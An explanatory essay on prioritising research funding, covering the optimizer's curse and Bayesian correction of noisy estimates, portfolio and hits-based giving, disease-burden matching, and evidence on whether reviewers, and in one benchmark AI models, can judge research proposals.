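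A problem can be a good choice even if its estimate is too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally noisy, the highest-rated problem is still the best bet, and the evaluator's only mistake is to overestimate its value. That mistake matters when a funder decides how much to spend on the problem, or whether to fund it at all. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose well or to estimate the value of what was chosen.

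Picking the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates had errors of about 50 lives for 15 well-studied charities and about 200 for 15 speculative ones. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Always funding the highest-rated well-studied charity saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the highest-rated charity overall.

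### Correcting a score of 100

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the evaluator would expect of such a problem before estimating it. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, then

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

where both spreads are standard deviations. For problems that differ by factors of ten, it makes sense to apply this to logarithms. Suppose true values have a spread of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of problems lie within a factor of 10 of the typical one. Estimates err by 1.4 orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 25 of the truth. Then w is 1/(1 + 1.4²), or 0.34. A problem estimated at 100 times the typical one is two orders of magnitude above it. The correction reduces this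 to 0.68 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 5.

On the 80,000 Hours scale, a four-point lead has shrunk to 1.4 points. When two problems' scores are equally noisy and differ by four points, the higher-scoring problem is truly better only about 72% of the time.

Multiplying three guesses can easily produce an error of 1.4 orders of magnitude. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of about 6, or 0.8 orders of magnitude, the product is off by about 1.4 orders of magnitude when the three errors are independent and 2.4 when they are identical. The table shows the corrected values for an estimate of 100 times the typical problem.

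| Error in the estimate, in orders of magnitude | True values vary by 0.5 | True values vary by 1 | True values vary by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (one noisy factor) | 3.6 | 17 | 53 |
| 1.4 (three independent errors) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 2.4 (three identical errors) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

An evaluator who corrects each estimate with the right prior doesn't need a further correction for having compared many problems. In titotal's simulation with equally noisy estimates, the corrected value of the top charity was as likely to be too low as too high.

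The factor of 5 compares the problem with another whose estimate is equally noisy. If someone knew that the other problem was typical, the first would have about 27 times the other's expected value, because a lognormal distribution's mean is well above its median. About 60% of that expected value comes from a 5% chance that the problem is more than 100 times as good as the typical one. But a problem chosen at random would already have 14 times the expected value of the typical one, also because the mean is above the median, so the high estimate only about doubles the problem's expected value.

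### When the tails are heavier

The correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion because it assumes bell curves. With a heavier-tailed prior, the proportion depends on the size of the estimate. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, uses experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where most changes achieve almost nothing and a few achieve a lot. Modest measured gains, which are probably luck, should therefore be shrunk by a larger proportion than very large gains, which are probably real.

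Their figures imply that Microsoft should treat a measured gain of 0.054% as about 0.010%, less than a fifth of the measurement, but a gain of 0.081% as 0.050%, more than three-fifths. A bell-curve prior with the same mean and variance would reduce both gains to about 40% of their measured size. If research problems resemble changes to Bing, evaluators should be very sceptical of moderately high scores and more willing to believe the most extreme ones.

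This works only if very large errors are rare. Each Bing test typically involves about 20 million randomly assigned users, so its error closely follows a bell curve and a huge accidental gain is nearly impossible. But one bad assumption can make an estimate of a research problem wrong by a factor of a thousand. titotal notes that heavy tails in the errors make the curse worse, while heavy tails in the true values make it milder. When the errors have the heavier tails, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a mistake than from an exceptional problem.

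### Is the correction usable?

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky made an influential case for discounting extreme estimates. Diners would rightly prefer a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-rating site accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average rating, to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 4.70 and the second 3.97.

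Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to extravagant claims. Suppose the value of a person's actions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is

X / (X² + 1)

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. The bigger claim deserves less weight because its error has grown along with it. People often try to be cautious by assuming that such a claim has a 99.99% chance of being worthless. That still leaves a claim of a million worth 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula makes it worth about a millionth.

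This conclusion depends on the bell curve. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that evaluators should adjust estimates towards a prior, but argued that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior suits cases like these. Ord added that even health programmes in poor countries aren't exactly lognormal, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. If the prior has a heavy enough tail, the adjusted estimate can keep rising as the claimed value grows.

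Karnofsky didn't recommend routinely calculating the adjustment, because formulas leave out much of what people know. Karnofsky preferred to state an intuition openly and look for several unrelated lines of evidence that agree. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst goes further and argues that the Bayesian remedy is usually unworkable. The remedy suits organisations with long records of both predictions and results, but nobody has such records for novel causes. The analyst argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution" and that inventing a prior only adds another guess.

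The table above supports this objection. With an error of 1.4, the corrected score could be from 1.7 to 22, depending on how much true values vary. The evaluator may also not know which estimates are noisiest. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and half of the estimates have an error of 0.5 and half an error of 3, but the evaluator can't tell which are which. An estimate of 2 should then count as about 0.8, and an estimate of 3 as only 0.5, because the higher one probably came from the noisy half. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this pattern and suggests that it could affect comparisons between fields as different as AI safety and cash transfers.

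But leaving an estimate uncorrected amounts to assuming that it has no error or that true values vary without limit, and both assumptions are worse than a rough guess. Evaluators can also learn something about the spread of the errors and the spread of the true values. If independent teams score the same problem and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, the error is at least that large. If scores across different problems have a standard deviation of 1.7, the true values have a standard deviation of about 1, since 1.7² is roughly 1.4² + 1². This method misses any error that all the teams share, so it tends to make the correction too small.

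Sometimes an evaluator can correct for a known weakness instead. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13 because almost all the evidence that treatment raises adult incomes comes from one experiment. Also applying the general formula to the full error would partly correct for the same luck twice.

Others think heavy tails are a reason to look for extreme opportunities. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that the true values of philanthropic projects plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude, so finding those in the highest order matters far more than anything else, and that unaided intuition tends to miss such differences. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* thought the curse was a minor problem for the same reason. The right-hand column of the table partly supports this. If true values vary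 by two orders of magnitude and the evaluator errs by 1.4 orders, a problem estimated at 100 times the typical one is still 22 times better after correction.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether scores differ more because problems differ or because evaluators make mistakes. When one enthusiast scores a speculative research field, mistakes seem the better default explanation. The likelihood of error justifies investigating a very high score before spending much on the field, but not ignoring the score, since even a small chance that it is right can account for most of the field's expected value.

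### Spreading money over several agendas

The curse doesn't by itself give a small donor a reason to divide a gift. Suppose all 30 charities in titotal's model had speculative estimates. On average, the top one would appear to save 457 lives per million dollars but would actually save 91. Splitting the money equally among the top three would narrow the gap between estimated and actual lives saved, but would save only 75 lives per million dollars. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should correct the estimates and give everything to the best charity, unless the gift is large enough to exhaust that charity's best opportunities.

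The correction matters more for a large funder. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between two agendas that have logarithmic returns and almost no other funding. The best split is in proportion to how promising they are. If one agenda looks 100 times as promising as the other, it should get $99 million and the other $1 million. If the correction reduces the ratio to 4.7, they should get about $83 million and $17 million.

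Backing many projects also makes at least one great success more likely. If each of 100 projects has a 1% chance, the probability is 63%. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that governments shouldn't judge a technology programme badly because many of its projects fail. They add that payoffs are so unequal that even a large portfolio's return depends heavily on luck. A research funder with 100 grants can't rely on results averaging out the way an insurer with thousands of similar claims can.

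Spreading money is most valuable when it helps the funder learn where to spend the rest. Suppose each of ten agendas has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good per dollar and otherwise does nothing. Putting the whole budget into one of them yields 10 units per dollar on average. If small trials of all ten cost a tenth of the budget and reveal which agendas work, there is a 65% chance of finding at least one, and putting the remaining money into it raises the average to about 59. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) similarly finds that companies should try many ideas in small tests rather than a few in large ones when most of the gains come from rare, large successes.

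In research, small early trials may not reveal much. The newly listed companies often changed places in the rankings, and their share prices moved almost at random. The tail exponent of the top quarter fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 by 1995, so the companies became much more unequal. If trials can't distinguish good agendas from bad ones, the funder in the example has wasted a tenth of the budget.

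Some funders also divide their money because they can't agree on a prior. A commenter from Coefficient Giving called the optimizer's curse an issue for the organisation and one of many reasons to favour "worldview diversification", dividing a budget among several broad views about what matters and what works. This limits the damage from one view's hugely inflated estimate, but only if the views rest on different assumptions, because an error they all share doesn't average out.

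## What research funders do with the three factors

Coefficient Giving uses the three factors to decide which fields to investigate and other tools to decide which grants to make. According to its *Custom grant portfolios*, it first chooses causes and then tries to maximise cost-effectiveness within each one. Between these two steps, staff interview experts, read the literature and sometimes make small exploratory grants to find out whether a field offers enough grants worth making, which a high score on the three factors can't establish. Coefficient Giving also delays entering some fields until it finds the right person to lead the work.

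### The changed weights

Coefficient Giving's 2018 *Cause Selection* looked for causes that were strong on some combination of the three criteria, without giving any one criterion priority. By November 2025 the organisation had shifted weight from tractability to importance, partly because a cause that looks intractable in year two may become tractable by year five, and staff found such shifts hard to predict. Their example is the campaign to let American cities build more housing, which won major changes in New York and California after earlier reforms had repeatedly failed.

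The new weights make sense if problems differ more in importance than in tractability. Suppose tractability varies by half an order of magnitude across problems and estimates of it err by a full order of magnitude. Under the usual correction for the optimizer's curse, a problem that looks ten times more tractable should count as only 1.6 times more tractable. If importance varies by two orders of magnitude and estimates of it err by one, a tenfold lead in importance should count as a 6.3-fold lead. But estimates of importance may be much noisier than that for speculative research, which would give an evaluator less reason to favour importance.

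The housing campaign is weaker evidence because a single success chosen in hindsight doesn't show how often causes that look hopeless become tractable. Political openings may also be a poor guide to scientific ones.

Coefficient Giving has noticed that the first dollars into a very neglected field can go especially far. This is what logarithmic returns predict, but it doesn't hold for a research field that needs an expensive instrument before it can produce anything. The organisation doesn't require a field to be neglected, because it also finds good opportunities in crowded fields that are important enough.

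### Cancer, tuberculosis and lead

Coefficient Giving illustrates neglectedness by comparing cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but receives about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. This disparity alone doesn't determine where the next research dollar should go.

If returns are logarithmic and the two diseases are equally tractable, the next dollar does 12.5 times (100/8) as much good on tuberculosis research as on cancer research. That is a lead of 2.2 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, which the organisation would treat as a close call. If returns follow a square root, a hundredfold difference in funding changes the good done by the next dollar by a factor of ten, so tuberculosis leads by a factor of 1.25. When η is below about 0.45, cancer research is the better choice.

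A disease's total death toll can also overstate what a particular line of research could achieve. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but a drug added to the standard treatment can't save those who never receive treatment. When Coefficient Giving assessed a trial of such a drug, it expected about 5.5 million people to be in treatment for the ordinary, drug-susceptible form, with a death rate of about 6%, or 330,000 deaths a year.

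The second example is lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year. It received only $10 million to $15 million a year from philanthropists, about a hundredth of what malaria and tuberculosis received, before Coefficient Giving launched its Lead Exposure Action Fund in 2024. The fund deployed $42 million in its first year.

This shows that a funder can change how neglected a cause is, but the amount spent isn't evidence of lives saved. The comparison also leaves out what governments and companies spend on removing lead. The best evidence of tractability comes from Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric. After the authorities acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. The turmeric finding came five years before the fund, and its value depended on officials willing to act on it.

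The lead fund also illustrates how quickly returns can fall as funding grows. If returns are logarithmic and annual spending rises from $12.5 million to $54.5 million, the last dollar of the $42 million increase does less than a quarter as much good as the first, and the average dollar does about 44% as much. A large funder that multiplied its whole budget by the initial score would therefore overestimate its effect by more than a factor of two.

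### 80,000 Hours on its own scores

80,000 Hours considers solvability typically the hardest factor to score, because scoring it requires predicting the future rather than measuring something that already exists. When a problem needs new techniques, the score is a judgement call, ideally informed by a survey of experts. 80,000 Hours also has no general way to account for effort that others will add later, and it considers its conversions between health, income and extinction risk extremely uncertain.

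Its main warning is that different assumptions can greatly change the result, so an incomplete model may mislead someone who would have done better with a broader qualitative analysis or common sense. It therefore treats the scores as one kind of evidence among several. It still argues that they are useful, because they can reveal large differences that intuition misses and make assumptions visible for others to criticise.

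80,000 Hours suggests that people choosing a career add up to four points to a problem's score for personal fit. Four points represent a factor of 100, which is also the gap it looks for between two problems before trusting their ranking. A researcher who would be outstanding in one field and unmotivated in another can therefore often ignore the difference between the fields' scores.

Groups need different advice, because a large group that sends everyone to the top-ranked problem will soon exhaust the best opportunities there. 80,000 Hours recommends that a group work out how its people would ideally be spread across problems and which way the current spread should move. Each member then considers their comparative advantage. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in field A or 8 in field B, while Ben would do 9 in A or 2 in B. If both choose A, and the second person there achieves half as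 much as they would alone, together they do at most 14.5 units. If Ana takes B and Ben takes A, they do 17, even though Ana is better than Ben at A and A is the better field for both.

### The cost-effectiveness of one project

For individual grants in health and science, Coefficient Giving uses a simpler calculation:

social return = benefits per year × years of benefit × chance of success / cost

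It values a year of healthy life at $100,000, converts gains in income into the same unit, and currently looks for a return of at least about 2,000. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) works through the tuberculosis trial, which tested whether adding a cheap statin to standard treatment would save lives:

- About 5.5 million people would be in treatment when the final trial ended, eight years later.
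- If the drug worked, 60% of them, or 3.3 million, would take it.
- It would cut their death rate from 6% to 5.4%, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year.
- Each death prevented would save 27 years of healthy life, so a year's use would be worth about $54 billion.
- The grant would bring the treatment into use one year earlier.
- The trials had a 40% chance of success, and the whole programme would cost about $7 million.

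The return is $54 billion × 0.4 / $7 million, or about 3,000. The trial itself cost $320,000. Dividing by that would raise the return to more than 67,000 but give one grant all the credit for a treatment that also needed later trials and a rollout.

More than a year later, staff thought they should have put the chance of success at 30% and the speed-up at three years. They also thought widespread use might take 18 years rather than eight. The model assumes cases fall by 2% a year, so the longer wait reduces the number of patients by nearly a fifth. Together, these changes multiply the estimate by 0.75 × 3 × 0.82, or about 1.8.

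The speed-up matters most here, and it is another way of measuring neglectedness. Staff estimated a longer speed-up partly because the researcher had few other possible funders. Evaluators making a project estimate still have to judge the three factors, but they judge them for a particular piece of work, so they can't easily combine one project's costs with a whole field's benefits.

The estimate for the lead fund's grant for a handheld device that detects lead in paint relies on an even longer chain of guesses. Staff gave the device a 50% chance of becoming a standard method. They assumed that paint causes 5% of the harm from lead in poorer countries, that countries with a fifth of the harm would adopt the device, and that adoption would remove 32% of the harm from paint there. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of 0.16% in a yearly burden worth about $2.3 trillion. Staff gave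 the device's development 10% of the credit for this reduction, assumed that the grant would bring the device forward by eight years, and gave the grant 80% of the credit for the speed-up. The result was a return of about 6,500.

Staff also gave ranges for most of these guesses and found that the return stays above 2,000 when only one guess is set to its pessimistic value. But it falls to about 1,600 when adoption and the share of credit are both set that way. It is about 530 with every range at its pessimistic end and about 320,000 with every range at its optimistic end. Changing one guess at a time is therefore falsely reassuring when the same enthusiasm could have affected them all.

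This method suits applied research, where someone can trace how a project would help people, but it works poorly for basic research, such as a study of cell division in frogs, because nobody can list the eventual uses in advance.

### Imagining a doubled field

A funder deciding whether to enter a field can ask what doubling the field's resources would buy. Suppose a field spends $20 million a year. The funder might decide that another $20 million would pay for ten new research groups at $1.5 million each and a shared instrument for $5 million. It then estimates how much of the problem the new groups and instrument would solve, and multiplies that by the problem's importance.

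The list should include the people needed as well as the prices. If only four more scientists are qualified to lead a group, nobody can spend $9 million of the planned money, and the evaluator should lower the tractability estimate or include the cost of training. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for proven approaches, untested ones that a small trial could check, related fields with a good record, and long shots that could solve much of the problem.

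Listing what a field would do with double its current funding helps evaluators avoid giving it an ordinary tractability score without knowing how it would use the money. This works less well when a field has so little funding that doubling it might pay for only one more researcher, or when the field's next advance will come from an idea nobody has had yet.

### Hits-based giving

A funder who expects a few successes to produce most of the good may choose projects that will probably fail. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected values are equal, but staff suspect their models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic,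 which gives them a reason to prefer the safer grant.

To fund research this way, a funder needs rough odds of success, a best case, a worst case, and people with a strong track record. Coefficient Giving still considers importance, neglectedness and tractability, both for the wider cause and for the particular approach. It requires a clear idea of what success would look like, but not strong evidence or consensus, because requiring either would rule out most novel work.

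One of Coefficient Giving's successes began in 2017 with a grant to David Baker's laboratory, which was struggling to attract sustained funding for using machine learning to design proteins. The laboratory's tools are now central to the field, and Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He was already a leading scientist, so the funding may mainly have made the tools available sooner. Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments. Its funding for gene drives, which could spread useful genes through mosquito populations, has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved anyone from malaria. Many of its other science projects finished without materially advancing their fields.

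Funders can't tell from historical successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, how many failures to expect for each success. A funder's own record may not help much either. A programme with a 1% hit rate is ten times as valuable as one with a 0.1% hit rate, but a run of 100 failures is only about 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate.

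A 2011 study described in *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on the NIH, provides better evidence. It compared NIH-funded scientists with similar scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives scientists more time and more freedom to change direction. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more novel and highly cited papers, and also more flops, which is the pattern a hits-based funder would hope for. But the institute also gives detailed feedback and demands less paperwork, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating risk.

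Averaging reviewers' scores may work against hits. A proposal that three reviewers each score 5 out of 10 gets the same average as one they score 1, 5 and 9. When averages were equal, scientists in an experiment with invented scores preferred the proposals that divided reviewers. Whether divisive proposals are more innovative remains untested.

### Matching money to disease burden

Public agencies often face pressure to spend in proportion to the harm each disease does. This can be the right rule. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar on a disease does I × T / R units of good, where I is importance, T is tractability and R is total spending. Moving money between diseases stops helping when this value is the same for all of them, so

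best R is proportional to I × T

Suppose all diseases are equally tractable. If returns to research are logarithmic, funding should be proportional to disease burden. If returns grow with the square root of funding instead, funding should be proportional to the square of the burden. A disease with eight times the burden of another should then get 64 times the money, which isn't far from the hundredfold gap in funding between cancer and tuberculosis.

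This method needs reliable figures for burden and spending. Sampat reports that studies from around 2000 gave mixed answers on whether NIH funding matched disease burden, depending on whether they measured burden by deaths, disability or cost. The NIH had no system it was willing to defend for classifying grants by disease until it introduced one in 2008. Sampat and colleagues used that system in 2013 and found strong correlations between funding and both deaths and hospital stays.

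Spending can correlate strongly with burden without being proportional to it. If three diseases have burdens of 1, 2 and 4 and budgets of 1, 4 and 16, the correlation is 0.99, but the disease with the largest burden gets four times as much per unit of burden as the one with the smallest. These studies also take little account of scientific opportunity.

Matching spending to disease burden can protect a budget from strong disease lobbies and scientists' preferences. But an agency should consider total spending on each disease, not just its own. Suppose two diseases are equally harmful and tractable, and companies spend $300 million on the first and nothing on the second. If an agency splits $500 million equally, the totals are $550 million and $250 million. If it gives $100 million to the first and $400 million to the second, both totals are $400 million, provided the companies don't react.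 Spillovers also make it less informative to label spending by disease, since about half of the patents that Azoulay and colleagues traced to extra NIH money were for other diseases.

### Targeted programmes and open calls

An agency can choose the topics it wants studied or let scientists propose their own. During the Second World War, the US government's Committee on Medical Research worked with the military to choose urgent problems, and coordinated everything from laboratory work to manufacturing. The committee contributed to the mass production of penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments. Vannevar Bush, who directed its parent agency, stressed that many wartime advances relied on basic research from before the war. Choosing topics may have worked so well partly because much of the unpredictable basic research was already done.

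After the Second World War, the NIH mostly funded scientists' own proposals. Cassius Van Slyke, the head of its new grants programme, argued in 1946 that unplanned lines of research often lead to more important findings than the planned ones. An official review in 1965 found that the agency's targeted contracts varied considerably more in quality than its ordinary grants.

Later evidence doesn't clearly favour either approach. A 2017 study by Li, Azoulay and Sampat found no systematic link between how targeted or applied an NIH grant was and whether it led to a patent, directly or through a citation. In Myers's study, the higher productivity of targeted grants disappeared after accounting for which scientists and fields received them. Sampat points out that researchers have rarely evaluated large targeted programmes such as the War on Cancer.

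Targeted funding makes sense when the funder knows which step is missing and can offer the large sums needed to get scientists to switch topics. It can also support work that scientists avoid because it earns them little credit. Open calls make sense when scientists know better than the funder where progress is likely, provided reviewers can recognise the promising proposals.

| Decision | Suitable method | What it needs | Mistake it helps to avoid |
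|---|---|---|---|
| Which fields to investigate | Three-factor estimate | Rough importance, funding and tractability | Choosing whatever is familiar |
| Whether to enter a field | Imagining a doubling | A list of what the money would buy and who would do the work | Funding a field that can't use the money |
| Whether to make an applied grant | Project cost-effectiveness | A path from the project to its benefits, with odds, speed-up and full costs | Crediting one project with a whole field's value |
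| Which long shots to back | Hits-based giving | Best and worst cases, rough odds, people with strong records | Rejecting unusual work for lack of proof or consensus |
| How to divide a health research budget | Matching disease burden | Burden and total spending for each disease | Letting lobbies or habit set the shares |
| How to fill a known gap | Targeted programme | Knowledge of the missing step and money to attract scientists | Waiting for scientists to move unprompted |
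| How to find unexpected ideas | Open call | Reviewers who can recognise promising work | Relying on the funder's guess about where progress will come |

Disease-burden matching treats all diseases as equally tractable, so it is the only method in the table that doesn't require anyone to judge the work's chance of success.

### Can anyone judge tractability in advance?

NIH review panels score each proposal's likely scientific impact, which combines the value of the research with its chance of success. Sampat considers a 2015 study by Li and Agha the strongest evidence on how well these scores work. Among funded grants, better scores predicted more publications, more highly cited publications and more patents, even after accounting for indicators of the applicant's prestige. Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2016 and found that scores were less predictive within the narrow range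 near today's stricter funding cut-offs.

Both findings can be right. If scores and results have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, and both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top fifth is only about 0.26. Reviewers may be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones but not the best from the very good, and an agency that can fund only one application in ten has to make that harder choice. Since no one observes what the rejected projects would have achieved, the data can't fully test reviewers' judgement.

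Overruling the scores doesn't seem to help, at least for postdoctoral fellowships. Ginther and Heggeness found in 2020 that fellows whom NIH staff had chosen at their discretion had worse careers than those chosen by score. Li found in 2018 that reviewers favour applicants whose work is close to their own but also know more about its quality, and that the extra knowledge outweighs the bias.

Judging proposals in a young field may be harder. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than by chance. After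 the discussions, judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others did no better than chance. Because there were so few pairs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The models were partly misled by how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the researchers had been told not to focus on.

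Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% figure doesn't measure how well experts predict success. It also describes unusually clear cases, so the 53% figure is a better guide to how much two experts' first impressions would agree. An analysis of the recorded discussions attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from valuing or combining importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17%, which is a good reason to let evaluators talk before anyone averages their scores.

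An earlier test, *TastyBench*, compared models' judgements with how quickly papers actually gained citations. The models of 2025 predicted this badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a poor measure of a project's worth.

Funders could learn more by recording their own predictions. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast how likely their grants are to succeed and later check the results. For modest goals, such as completing a trial or validating a device, a few years of forecasts could show whether staff are too optimistic. For projects with a 1% chance of a major discovery, even a hundred results would reveal little about whether the forecasts were accurate.
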